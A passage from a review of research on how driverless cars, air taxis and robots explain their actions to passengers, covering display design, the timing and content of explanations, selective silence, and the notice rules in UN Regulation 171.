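Riders had first seen pictures of such screens in the questionnaire, which probably prompted some of these answers. Most riders also expected screens to increase passengers' trust, though a few thought they would do so mainly for other people.

In a second study, 77 people sat in the same bus while it was parked and watched a film of the road ahead. In one scene the bus braked for a pedestrian, and in the other it turned at a sharp bend. Each person saw one scene three times, with the bus's explanation given as text, as icons or as graphics drawn over a live picture of the road.

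The live picture was the most popular choice, with 40% of the votes against 30% each for text and icons. But people rated text as easier to understand than the live picture, by half a point out of five, and said they would be less inclined to press the emergency button with text. Their comments suggest this was because the picture made it obvious that the bus had detected the pedestrian, by drawing a box around her, but not what the bus would do next. Several people wanted to know this, and one wrote that the system should also tell passengers that the bus would brake. Detecting the pedestrian and responding to her correspond to the first and last rows of the table of stages, and text was the easiest way to explain the response.

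People found the displays more helpful in the braking scene than in the turning scene, and also trusted the bus more when it braked, with both ratings about 0.7 points higher out of five. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest that passengers need such displays more for hazards than for changes of direction. However, the researchers had deliberately made the bus turn late, so people may have disliked the turn itself. The study also didn't test a version without a display, so it can't show how much any of the displays helped.

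### Paths in the air

A car passenger can usually guess much of the route from the road, but an air taxi, a small aircraft for short city trips, has no road to follow and can also climb or descend. In *Come Fly With Me*, Colley, Meinhardt and colleagues (2023) showed 99 people simulated flights over New York in a pilotless air taxi. Each person watched eight videos, one without the route drawn and seven that drew it in different ways, including a map, a row of pins and a tunnel. A line of arrowheads along the route worked best, raising trust from 3.06 to 4.03 out of 5 and lowering workload from 10.7 to 6.9 out of 20 compared with no display.

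The researchers then tested the line in virtual reality with 24 other people, on flights of about five minutes. With the line, people rated the aircraft as more predictable and understandable (4.29 out of 5, versus 3.21 without it), but trust rose only from 3.86 to 4.15. In the 2023 car study, showing the planned path barely changed how clear the next action seemed. The comparison is rough because the questions differed between the studies, but it fits the idea that a drawn path helps more where the surroundings give fewer clues.

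Passengers' overall situation awareness did not improve in either air taxi study. Passengers looked at the line more often when other aircraft were nearby, and one said it helped him judge whether another air taxi would cross his route. Another passenger recommended the line for people who get motion sickness, because they could anticipate sudden movements. Two people disliked the line, and one of them said it made the flight feel like a roller coaster.

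### What robotaxis show

Fortune (2017) reported that the passenger screens in Waymo's driverless minivans emphasised pedestrians and cyclists, and showed trees and buildings only about every five seconds. Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, an interview from around 2019 with Waymo's head of design research, Ryan Powell, describes a later version that showed the car's path as a green line. It showed pedestrians and cyclists as moving figures made of laser points, because riders liked to see the figures' arms and legs move.

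This display used all three stages selectively. It showed detected objects and the planned path continuously, but it didn't draw most predictions and described the relevant ones in text. A message at the bottom of the screen might state that the car was waiting for pedestrians to clear before turning. The message also identified the one object that mattered. The car added a sound only when it needed the rider's attention, for example if it braked suddenly for something the rider couldn't see.

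In slides with safety figures up to June 2025, Waymo invited riders to follow the car's route and what it "sees" on the passenger screen. The company then redesigned the interface for its new vehicle, the Ojai. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), the vehicle has three screens whose content depends on which seats are occupied. A lone rider gets full controls on the nearest screen, while the others may show a simplified trip status or a media player. A "Calm Mode" dims the screen and shows very little trip information.

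Calm Mode suits riders who no longer feel the need to check on the car. In the 2021 Ulm study, one participant predicted that a display would become annoying once people trusted the vehicle, and wanted to be able to turn it down. In 56 interviews by Wintersberger and colleagues, which the Ulm paper cites, people wanted less feedback in situations where they trusted the car more. But a rider in Calm Mode has less information if the car does something unexpected.

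By August 2026, riders in the Ojai could also use a voice assistant based on Google's Gemini model, according to Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026). It can change the temperature or talk about a nearby monument. It runs separately from the driving system and has no access to real-time driving data. If a rider asks why the car has just stopped, the assistant can describe how Waymo's cars generally behave, but any specific reason it gave for the stop would be a guess.

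The accounts from Waymo and Google Design describe what riders liked, but give no figures on how well riders could predict the car's actions. According to the 2023 Ulm paper, an independent study by Häuslschmid and colleagues (2017) measured trust in a similar display. It compared a miniature picture of the surrounding traffic, based on Tesla's display, with an animated chauffeur. The miniature raised trust the most, though participants disagreed widely about whether such a display was necessary.

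### What a tidy picture leaves out

Waymo once used laser points to show passengers nearby vehicles, as it did with pedestrians. Lasers reflect only off the sides of a vehicle facing the sensor, so the vehicles looked half-finished. Google Design reports that the designers worried this would make riders doubt how well the car understood its surroundings, so they replaced the points with flat blue rectangles.

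The tidier picture was probably also more accurate here, because the missing half was a normal result of how the sensor works and didn't mean that the car had failed to recognise the vehicle. The flicker in the 2022 Ulm videos, however, came partly from real uncertainty in the software. Smoothing it away might well have raised trust by hiding this weakness. A designer who judges displays only by trust ratings can't tell these two cases apart.

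Simplifying the display can also hide the reason for an action. The prediction software in the 2023 study produced six possible paths for each vehicle over the next three seconds, but the display drew only the most probable one to avoid clutter. Suppose an oncoming van has a 70% chance of going straight and a 30% chance of turning across the car's path. A cautious car slows down because a 30% chance of a collision course is too high to ignore, but the screen shows the van going straight, so the passenger sees no reason to brake. Colouring the line to show uncertainty would show the passenger that the forecast might be wrong, but not that the car was slowing for a possible turn.

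Rejected plans disappear in the same way. When a car comes up behind a parked lorry, waiting may score only slightly better than driving round it. The screen shows a path that ends behind the lorry, and if a gap opens in the traffic, the path jumps to the other lane. A faint second line could prepare the passenger for the change. But drawing an alternative for every decision would clutter the screen at least as much as the predictions that viewers disliked in 2022. It would make more sense to show a doubt or an alternative only when it affects what the car is doing or is likely to do soon.

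The Ulm researchers doubt that manufacturers will choose displays that reveal their cars' weaknesses to customers. They suggest using such displays in online videos to teach the public what the technology can and can't do. For safety, a driver who has to supervise the car needs to see more of its uncertainty than a rider in the back of a Waymo does.

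## Should the explanation come before the action, and must it say why?

Many displays researchers tested on passengers combined several kinds of information, so it is hard to tell what people gained from any one fact or from learning it early. Spoken messages are easier to test because a researcher can leave out the reason, or play the same sentence before or after the car acts.

### What, why or both

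In the braking experiment that Koo and colleagues published in 2014, 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator at Stanford University. They controlled the car themselves, but it braked automatically if, for example, a pedestrian suddenly stepped into the road. One group heard only what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard only why ("Obstacle ahead"), another heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"), and the rest heard nothing.

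The researchers compared six measures of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. The groups differed significantly on only one, the number of times a driver strayed over the edge of the road. Drivers who heard only the what message did this 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 for those who heard both messages. With 16 drivers in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.7. The result also calls for some caution because, even if the messages had no effect, six unrelated measures would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant difference.

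The why message, "Obstacle ahead", helped only drivers who also heard the what message. On its own, it made no difference to driving compared with silence. So the experiment is better evidence against using a what message alone than for using a why message alone.

The message "Car is braking" was true, but it made people steer badly. Koo and colleagues suggest that it encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car, including the steering, which the car did not control. They also suggest that it left drivers wondering what the car was braking for. The message added little, because drivers could hear the simulated brakes. Drivers who heard "Obstacle ahead" knew to look for something in the road. They could also infer that the car would brake, because the researchers had told everyone beforehand that it braked automatically for safety.

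After the drive, participants rated how anxious, annoyed and frustrated they had felt. The paper reports that they felt worst when they heard both messages and best when they did not hear the what message. Only the direction of this result is usable, because the published figures don't fit the scoring the paper describes. Each score is supposed to be an average of ratings from 1 to 10, but the reported averages are above 10. Higher scores are also supposed to mean better feelings, yet the group described as feeling worst has the highest score. Participants also rated the car more favourably, on qualities such as helpfulness and reliability, when the message included the reason.

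The message that went with the safest driving was therefore also the least pleasant. Koo and colleagues think it gave drivers too much to take in during an emergency. The alert came only about a second before the braking, and the combined message takes about two seconds to say, so the car was probably already slowing down when drivers heard the end of it. The same words might have been less stressful with more notice. The researchers recommend giving both messages when safety is critical and only the reason at other times.

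### Before or after the car acts

All the messages in that experiment were meant as advance warnings, so it could not show whether early explanations work better than late ones. Du, Haspiel and colleagues tested this in 2019 in *Look who's talking now*. They put 32 people in a simulated level 4 car, which did all the driving and did not let them take over. Each person took four rides of six to eight minutes. On every ride the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as changing its route or pulling over for a police car.

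The car explained nothing on one ride. On another it explained each action seven seconds before taking it, and on a third within a second after. On the fourth it explained what it planned to do and then asked for permission. The explanations gave both the action and its cause, as in "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead."

People trusted the car most when it explained in advance, significantly more than on each of the other three rides. But the average trust rating across the rides with early and late explanations did not differ significantly from the rating for the silent ride. Anxiety and mental workload also did not change significantly, but both were low on every ride (averages of 2.6 out of 7 and 3.5 out of 20), so an explanation could not have reduced them much.

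Each kind of ride had its own set of events, a weakness in the comparison that Du and colleagues don't list among the study's limitations.

| Ride | What the car responded to |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Road construction, a swerving vehicle, a police car stopped at the roadside |
| Explanation before | An oversized vehicle blocking the road, heavy traffic, an approaching police car |
| Explanation after | A police car stopped at the roadside, a truck that stopped abruptly, a hazard on the road |
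| Permission | An approaching police car, unclear lane markings, a vehicle with flashing hazard lights |

A truck that stops abruptly is probably more alarming than a slow approach to an oversized vehicle. People might therefore have trusted the ride with late explanations less even if timing made no difference. The researchers varied the order of the rides and events, but the truck still always appeared on the ride with late explanations. They could have avoided this problem by rotating the events among the four kinds of ride.

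The experiment also measured people's attitudes without testing whether they could predict what the car would do next. One question in the trust survey asked to what extent people could predict the car's behaviour from moment to moment, but the researchers reported only the overall trust score.

### Earlier studies of cars

Du and colleagues thought that timing could explain why earlier studies had disagreed about whether explanations raise trust. In *Understanding driver responses to voice alerts of autonomous car operations* (Koo, Shin and colleagues, 2016), drivers in a simulator heard a voice alert before the car braked automatically. According to Du and colleagues, the alert reduced drivers' anxiety and increased their alertness, sense of control and liking for the car. They also report that Forster and colleagues (2017) found higher ratings for trust and usability when a car explained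 its upcoming actions aloud.

The exception was an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2018), in which the car asked the driver to take over and explained why afterwards. According to Du and colleagues, the explanation made people feel they better understood the system and the reasons for its requests, but did not significantly raise their trust.

This pattern fits the idea that explanations raise trust only if they come first, but timing wasn't the only difference between the studies. Körber and colleagues explained why the driver had to take over, while the other studies explained something the car was about to do. A request to take over means the automation has reached a limit. A driver who understands that limit has no obvious reason to trust the car more, so better understanding without higher trust could be a good result.

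Du and colleagues also describe the 2014 braking experiment inconsistently. They list it in their introduction among studies in which explanations failed to promote trust or preference, but in their discussion among studies in which explanations increased trust. Both descriptions have some basis, since the reason improved opinions of the car but the combined message made drivers feel worse. Without that study, the case for timing rests on two studies with early explanations and one with late ones.

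The results for anxiety also differed. The 2016 alert reduced it, but the advance explanations in 2019 did not. Du and colleagues point out that participants in the 2016 study were partly driving the car themselves, so an unexplained stop would have clashed with what they were doing. Passengers in a fully automated car have less reason to be startled when it slows down.

Better ratings don't necessarily mean that people know more. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) compared eight ways of adding information to a takeover request with a version that had none. The 225 online participants rated the versions with information more highly, but abstract information did not improve their situation awareness on an objective measure. If Körber's participants felt they understood the requests better,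 that feeling might not have helped them drive.

Du and colleagues tested only two times for the explanation, seven seconds before the action and just after it. *Optimising Timing of Explanations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Bairy, 2025) develops an algorithm that chooses when to explain using a model of where the passenger is likely to be paying attention, so the best time could vary from one ride to the next.

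### A robot that announces its next task

Robot experiments can test what and why messages on people busy with something other than driving. In *Effects of Proactive Explanations by Autonomous Systems on Human-Robot Trust* (Zhu, 2020), participants played a computer game with their backs to a robot. To clear coloured blocks from a board, they needed resources of the same colours, which the robot "collected" by turning to face one of four coloured markers. The game showed roughly how much of each resource they had, but they had to turn round to see which one the robot was collecting.

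Every 45 seconds, the robot could switch to collecting a different colour. In one session it switched without a message. In another it announced the switch with a message such as "I am going to collect red resources." In a third it also gave the reason, which was that the player was low on that colour and might need a lot of it.

Thirty-two people took part, and Zhu analysed trust ratings from 21 of them, excluding sessions in which the experimenter had to step in. Video showing how often people turned round was available for 17.

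| | No message | What message | What and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in trust since before the game | −0.40 | +0.45 | +0.77 |
| Share of the session spent looking round at the robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

Zhu compared the conditions using *Bayes factors*, which measure how many times more probable the results are if two conditions differ than if they don't. A value above 3 is substantial evidence for a difference, and a value between one third and 3 is inconclusive. For trust, the factor was 7.8 for the what message against no message and 42 for the longer message against no message. It was only 1.3 between the two messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether including the reason affected trust.

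The trust questionnaire favoured a talking robot. Three of its 14 questions asked how often the robot would provide feedback, provide appropriate information and communicate with people, and a silent robot will naturally score badly on these. Average trust differed by about 1.2 points between the silent session and the one with the longer message, where one point equals ten percentage points on the questionnaire. An average gap of 5.4 points on those three questions would produce that difference even if people answered the other 11 identically. Zhu did not report scores for individual questions.

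Turning round is a better measure of whether the messages were useful, because someone who knows what the robot is doing has less need to check. On average, participants looked at the robot for about 25 seconds in every ten minutes with no message and 15 seconds with the longer one. Comparing these two conditions directly gave strong evidence of a difference (a Bayes factor of 23), but the test across all three conditions was inconclusive and the sample was small, so the result is only promising. Some participants told Zhu afterwards that they had checked the robot more often when it was silent because they had no other way to learn its status.

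Several participants found the longer message wordy and unnecessary. The reason was always the same apart from the colour, so they could have worked it out themselves after hearing it once or twice. A fairer test of whether people need to hear the reasons would vary them. For instance, the robot might sometimes switch because a marker was out of reach.

The "what" message worked better here than in the 2014 car because it gave people information they didn't have. The players couldn't see the robot without turning round, so hearing which colour it would collect saved them a look. The drivers already knew from the sound that the car was braking, but they didn't know about the obstacle. Whether an announcement must include the reason depends partly on which fact, the action or the reason, the person doesn't already know and can use.

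### Explaining a failure before it happens

A robot can also warn that it is about to fail. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) filmed a robot that had to pick a screw from a bin and put it in a tray called a caddy. A person had emptied the bin, moved it while the robot was reaching for a screw, or put the caddy out of reach.

The robot worked through a list of steps. In the simplest version, when a step failed, the robot said only that it could not complete its task. A second version also said which step had failed, for example that the robot could not pick up a screw because it had not detected one. The third version continuously checked the conditions that each step relied on. When one no longer held, the robot named the problem and said what it would be unable to do, before attempting the action that would probably fail.

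Each of the 186 online viewers watched three videos, each showing a different version of the robot and a different kind of failure. Average trust was 3.66 out of 7 for the robot that gave no reason, 4.08 for the one that explained a failure after detecting it, and 4.47 for the one that predicted the failure. When asked which explanation they preferred, 127 viewers chose the prediction. The researchers also asked viewers to pick the cause of each failure from a list.

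| What had gone wrong | Correct with no reason | Correct after a detected failure | Correct after a predicted failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone had moved the bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

Viewers clearly understood the failures better with the third version, but this doesn't show that the earlier timing helped, because the early message also named the actual problem, while the late one named only the step that had failed. The robot could have given the better reason after failing, too. To test timing, the researchers would have needed to play the same sentence, such as one saying that the bin was empty, before the robot reached for a screw in some videos and after it failed in others.

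Ratings of timing have the same problem, because they seem to depend partly on what the message said. The two late messages came at the same point in the robot's work, yet viewers rated the one with a reason as better timed (4.35 against 3.76 out of 7). Viewers' answers about whether the robot should have spoken sooner did not differ significantly between the two late messages.

A true reason can also mislead. When the robot at the empty bin reported that it could not detect a screw, 52% of viewers concluded that the bin held screws the robot couldn't see, compared with 5% when the robot gave no reason. The report was accurate, but it suggested a fault in the robot's vision. A co-worker might then clean the camera instead of refilling the bin. The message "Obstacle ahead" avoids this mistake because it describes the road, which the driver can check, rather than a step in the car's software.

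An explanation can still be worth giving after the action. *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (2025) reports two online studies, with 600 participants in total, in which people watched a video that gave them high or low expectations of a robot and then saw it fail. They responded significantly better when the robot explained its failure than when it didn't. The studies did not include an early warning for comparison, but they are evidence against any general claim that an explanation is useless once the action is over.

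### When people don't want the action

People had little reason to oppose most of the actions in these experiments. A passenger is usually glad to avoid a traffic jam, and the players needed the resources that the robot collected. *Explaining Before or After Acting?* (Stange and Kopp, 2021) instead studied an undesirable behaviour by a social robot, which explained the behaviour either before or after carrying it out.

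Before collecting the data, Stange and Kopp registered their prediction that the early explanation would improve people's opinion of the robot and its behaviour. Instead, people found the behaviour less desirable when the robot explained it beforehand. In further analyses, people who heard the explanation first felt less uncertain about what would happen next, but they also felt less in control, trusted the robot less and wanted less contact with it. These results are weaker evidence because the researchers had not planned the analyses in advance.

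People probably didn't dislike explanations as such. An earlier experiment, *Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations* (Stange and Kopp, 2020), examined the content of a robot's explanations for surprising or undesirable behaviour. *Tell Me Why (and What)! Self-Explanations for Autonomous Social Robot Behavior* (Stange, 2022), the dissertation that brings the two experiments together, reports that explanations could make a robot's behaviour both more understandable and more desirable. Explanations that linked the action to its cause helped more than simpler ones. Zhu cites work by Stange and a colleague as showing that a reason alone did no better than a statement of the action alone. So people can respond well to hearing what a robot does and why, but still respond badly if they hear it before an action they don't want.

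Du and colleagues expected advance explanations to work because of *uncertainty reduction theory*, which communication researchers first developed to explain meetings between strangers. According to the theory, people trust someone more when they are less uncertain about what that person will do. But feeling able to predict a robot isn't enough to make people trust it. If it were, early explanations should raise trust for any action, yet the people in Stange and Kopp's experiment trusted the robot less even though they felt less uncertain.

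A better explanation of the results is that advance notice removes the surprise but doesn't change what people think of the action itself. Suppose a driverless taxi announces that it is leaving its usual route to avoid a traffic jam. The passenger learns about the change in time and also approves of it. If the taxi instead announces that it is collecting another passenger, he can predict the route just as well and is no more surprised, but he may be annoyed for the whole detour and would probably give the taxi a lower trust rating.

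Even this account doesn't fully explain the 2021 result. If notice had only failed to make the behaviour acceptable, people should have disliked it about equally in both conditions, but they disliked it more with notice. Perhaps an announcement makes an annoying act look deliberate, while an explanation afterwards works more like an excuse. Or perhaps people who hear about an unwanted action in advance expect a chance to refuse it, and feel powerless when they don't get one. The lower sense of control supports the second reason, but Stange and Kopp measured that feeling only in an exploratory analysis.

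Du's participants were passengers in a car, while Stange and Kopp's judged a social robot, and neither experiment directly compared welcome and unwelcome actions. The difference in their results might therefore have come from the type of machine as well as from the action. Stange concludes in her dissertation that a robot should consider the social situation when deciding when to explain and what to include.

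An announcement can be worth making even if it lowers trust or liking. If a robot is about to back into a narrow corridor, people behind it need to know, even if the announcement annoys them. In the 2014 car study, the drivers who felt worst strayed off the road least. Trust and prediction don't always change together, even when nobody objects to the action. In Cohen and colleagues' test of the robot Spot, text made people's predictions far more accurate but did not significantly change trust.

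### Asking for permission

If people dislike early warnings because they can't act on them, a chance to refuse should help. Du and colleagues predicted that people would trust the car most when it asked before acting. On the ride where it asked, passengers answered aloud, and if they said no, the car did not carry out the action.

Passengers rated this car as less trustworthy than the one that explained its action and went ahead, which they also preferred and rated as more intelligent. Du and colleagues suggest that the questions may have made the car seem unable to decide for itself, or that passengers found it tiring to judge each situation in a short time. Passengers reported a somewhat higher workload on this ride, but the difference was not significant.

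The choice of questions may have contributed. The car asked, "Emergency vehicle approaching, pull over and stop?" A competent driver would pull over without asking. It also asked, "Unclear lane lines, reroute?", which revealed that it had trouble reading the road. Both questions could have made the car seem less intelligent, whatever passengers thought of being asked. The emergency vehicle, a police car, also appeared on the ride with advance explanations, where the autonomous car announced that it was stopping and then stopped. The two events matched fairly closely, but passengers rated whole rides, so the ratings can't separate this event from the others.

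Permission did better when people ranked all four rides at the end of the experiment by how much they had trusted the car. The rides with permission and with advance explanations ranked about equally, well above the silent ride and the one with late explanations. The ranking question described the four methods and told people to base their answer on how the car had provided information, whereas the earlier questionnaire asked about qualities such as competence and reliability. People may well have appreciated being consulted by a car they considered less capable.

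Asking makes more sense when the person knows something that the machine doesn't. The deck officers who turned down a ship's planned manoeuvre could contact the other vessels, which the planner couldn't do. Passengers in the simulated car had no such advantage. The researchers had told them that the car could drive safely on its own and that they didn't need to watch the road. A passenger's opinion is also more useful on matters of taste, such as whether to take a longer but smoother route, than on whether to pull over for a police car.

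A machine can also announce an action and go ahead unless someone objects within a set time. The passenger would not have to answer every question but could still stop an unwanted detour. Du and colleagues mention a limited time to veto in their hypotheses, but the car they tested waited for approval, and they did not compare the two arrangements.

Researchers could use the taxi's detour to test the competing explanations. They could tell some passengers that the taxi was avoiding traffic and others that it was collecting another passenger. They could give the message before or after the turn, and add a cancel button to some of the rides with early messages. If surprise matters most, early messages should do better than late ones for both detours. If people mainly resent having no say, early messages should do worse only when the taxi is collecting another passenger, and the cancel button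 should remove most of the difference. Asking passengers to mark the taxi's next turn on a map would also show whether the early message helped them predict the route, whatever they thought of it.

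## How far ahead should the system speak, and when should it stay silent?

A message that comes too late is of little use. In Koo and colleagues' simulator, for example, the longest message probably ended after the braking had begun. A driver who supervises the automation needs even more time. When the car announces a lane change, she has to check the mirror and decide whether to prevent it.

An earlier announcement gives people longer to prepare, but the plan is more likely to change before the car carries it out. Suppose that in heavy traffic the planner has a 3% chance each second of dropping a lane change because the gap has closed. An announcement 3 seconds ahead would be right 91% of the time, one 7 seconds ahead 81%, and one 20 seconds ahead only 54%. Other actions are less likely to change. For example, a turn at the end of the street comes from the route, so the car can safely announce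 it much earlier than a move into a gap in traffic.

A spoken message also interrupts people. A passenger who is reading or watching a film has to stop, listen and find her place again. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) cites research by Bailey and Konstan showing that interruptions in the middle of a task cause more errors, delay and annoyance than interruptions at a natural break.

### Speaking at every event or only at some

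Hamid and colleagues tested whether a car could interrupt less by choosing when to speak. The 41 participants sat in the front passenger seat of a simulated driverless car, viewed through a virtual-reality headset. At different times they watched the road, did a counting task that had regular breaks for advertisements on a phone, or watched a video on the phone without breaks.

Everyone experienced two policies. Under one, the car described each event aloud as soon as it began. Under the other, it spoke immediately at one of the six events, waited 20 seconds before speaking at two and stayed silent at three. The researchers had fixed these choices beforehand, based on what the passenger could see and whether the information would still be useful later. Both policies used the same recordings.

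After each event, passengers rated the communication from 1 to 7. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the policy that always spoke and the second is for the selective policy.

| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective policy | Interruption | Appropriateness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.66 / 4.46 | 4.71 / 2.39 |
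| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90 / 1.63 | 4.37 / 4.61 | 3.85 / 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Immediate | 1.90 / 2.46 | 6.05 / 6.07 | 5.88 / 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Delayed | 4.02 / 2.56 | 4.17 / 5.20 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Delayed | 4.34 / 2.51 | 4.05 / 5.00 | 5.10 / 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 4.39 / 2.20 | 3.68 / 5.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 |

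On average, passengers felt less interrupted under the selective policy than under the policy of always speaking (2.14 versus 3.71) and rated it more appropriate (5.09 versus 4.50). They trusted the car's decisions about when to speak almost equally under both policies (4.95 and 4.96). They found the policy of always speaking more useful (4.51 versus 3.71).

Delaying a message worked better than withholding it. Both delayed messages concerned the end of the trip, so passengers lost little by hearing them 20 seconds later. They rated the delayed messages as more appropriate and less interruptive than immediate ones, and not significantly less useful. Almost all of the difference in usefulness came from the three silent events, where passengers received no message to use. Passengers rated silence as significantly more appropriate than speech only for the mild slowdown.

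The emergency vehicle provides a check on the ratings, because both policies played the same message at the same moment. Passengers still rated it half a point more interruptive under the selective policy, perhaps because a voice stands out more in a quiet car. Differences of that size at other events therefore mean little, but at the other five events interruption ratings were about 1.5 to 2.3 points lower under the selective policy.

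### Why some passengers wanted confirmation

Passengers watching the road could see the pedestrian, but a message would still have told them that the car had detected her. Without one, they could not tell whether it had detected her until it started to give way. One participant said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Others were glad not to hear about things they could already see.

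The more people had trusted driverless cars before the experiment, the more appropriate they found the selective policy compared with constant messages (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation for trust in the car's communication decisions was 0.72. The equal averages for trust therefore hide a disagreement between people who were comfortable with silence and people who wanted reassurance. A company that tested a quiet car only on enthusiasts would probably overestimate how much the public would like it.

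Several participants suggested a short acknowledgement, with the details later or not at all. If the passenger is already looking up, a screen could give this acknowledgement silently by outlining the pedestrian.

The headset also measured passengers' pupils while they watched the road. Compared with just before each event, their pupils were wider during the pedestrian and roadworks events when the car stayed silent than when it spoke. Hamid and colleagues take this as a sign that passengers still responded to what they saw. But pupils also widen with mental effort and worry, so the result doesn't show that people were comfortable with the silence.

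The participants were all between 19 and 30, and 33 of them had no experience of automated vehicles. Each person rated only 12 events in a session of about an hour, and someone who commutes in a driverless car every day might tire of the messages sooner. The selective policy was a fixed list, so the experiment didn't test whether software could recognise a good moment to speak. Because each event came with only one activity and one selective response, the results can't show, for example, whether a delayed message about the slowdown would have done better than silence.

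The car in this experiment never spoke long before an event, unlike Du and colleagues' car, which explained its actions seven seconds ahead. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether to speak at once, later or not at all, but not about how much notice people need. Participants also did not have to predict what the car would do.

### Which scenes make people want an explanation

The researchers chose the six events in that experiment and decided which were important. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) instead asked people which scenes needed explaining. Eighteen participants watched 38 short clips of real driving, imagined they were passengers, and rated from 1 to 10 how necessary an explanation was. The clips' average ratings ranged from 2.27 to 8.22.

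Participants saw more need for an explanation in near-crashes and, to a lesser extent, when the car changed lanes or slowed down. Pedestrians and stop signs made almost no difference. Shen and colleagues conclude that people want explanations for events they didn't expect, which supports the idea of predicting surprise. But even for near-crashes the correlation was only 0.18, so whether a clip showed one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ratings.

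Much of the remaining variation came from differences between people. A participant's rating of a clip typically differed from the clip's average by about 3 points. People agreed most about a clip with sudden braking and least about one in which a car gradually sped up. Participants whom the researchers classed as aggressive drivers gave ratings 18% lower than cautious drivers did. With only 18 participants, the 18% figure is rough, but a system that decided when to speak from the type of scene alone would speak too often for some passengers and too rarely for others.

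Near-crashes also leave the least time for an explanation. If another car suddenly cuts in, the driverless car has to brake at once, and a two-second sentence would finish too late to prepare anyone. The car can instead use a quicker signal, such as a sound, and explain afterwards.

Shen and colleagues also tried to automate the decision. Five annotators went through 1,103 clips and marked how necessary an explanation was and when it should come, looking for a moment between the first visible sign of the cause and the car's response. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict from the last four seconds of video whether an explanation was needed. It was better at recognising scenes with a strong need than scenes with a weaker one, possibly because people disagree more about the weaker cases.

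The annotators could mark only causes visible in the video. A car whose roof sensors detect a pedestrian behind a van could give an explanation earlier than an annotator would think possible.

Another approach is to compare the car's behaviour with what the passenger has asked for. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes a simulated car whose passenger can request fast driving, comfortable driving or a stop. A language model checks whether the car's action conflicts with the request, and the system explains the action only if it does. For example, if the passenger has asked to go fast and the car stops at a red light, the system tells her why. Because the model checks an action the car is already carrying out, the check can help the system decide whether to speak but not how early.

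### The notice that law requires

Regulators have already written rules about advance notice for cars that a driver has to supervise. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers level 2 driver assistance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, 61 parties apply it.

The regulation defines a manoeuvre as a change of path that takes the vehicle at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. So the notice rules for manoeuvres apply to lane changes and turns, but not to braking for a pedestrian, which many of the experiments studied. A driver can start a manoeuvre or confirm one that the system proposes. The regulation also mentions manoeuvres that the system starts by itself.

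Before a manoeuvre of that last kind, the original 2024 text requires the car to give the driver "sufficient notice to react" and to show the intended manoeuvre, "where possible" at least 3 seconds ahead. If the car instead began a spoken announcement of a lane change 3 seconds ahead and took 2 seconds to finish it, the driver would have only 1 second left to check the mirror and respond.

The regulation requires the car to tell the driver what it will do, but its rules on driver information don't require it to explain why. When the system proposes a manoeuvre for the driver to confirm, it must have a justifiable reason, and that reason must still apply when the car begins the manoeuvre.

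The 2024 text left other detailed requirements for system-initiated manoeuvres blank. UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024) filled in more of them and dropped the 3-second figure. It says the system must aim to give drivers enough notice to understand the manoeuvre and the traffic around them. The length of notice depends on how complex the manoeuvre is and how many other road users are present, and it can be shorter if a collision is imminent. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists the proposal as adopted, along with a change to its text.

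The proposal also states that flashing the turn signal doesn't count as informing the driver. The car must show the manoeuvre visually. It must also announce the start of a lane change in another way, such as by sound, unless it has established that the driver saw the display. This exception lets the car avoid interrupting a driver who has already seen its plan. In When2Talk, by contrast, silent events gave passengers no message at all.

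Regulators adopted a second series of amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. During the drafting, Norway's representative worried that extending the rules to hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might make driver assistance too similar to automated driving. Advance notice becomes more important when drivers have their hands off the wheel, because they need longer to intervene.

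Other road users also receive notice, because the 2024 text requires the indicator to run for at least 3 seconds before an automated lane change starts. The text counts the change as starting when a front tyre crosses the lane marking, so the car may already be moving towards the line during those 3 seconds. At 130 km/h, it travels about 108 metres in that time. The indication can be shorter if national traffic rules allow it and other road users still get enough notice. If the system cancels a lane change, it must alert the driver with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration.

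Neither 3-second rule cites a study. Du and colleagues' experiment offers some support for giving notice, but it can't show whether 3 seconds is enough for a driver who may need to stop a bad lane change.

The drafters discussed how quickly drivers react. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* lists a September 2024 paper by industry groups, the European Commission and Germany on lane changes and reaction time. But in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before amending them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. The chair of the drafting group replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety problems. The chair of the working party that oversees the regulation said it would welcome safety data from all delegations.

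## Do pedestrians need signals from driverless cars?

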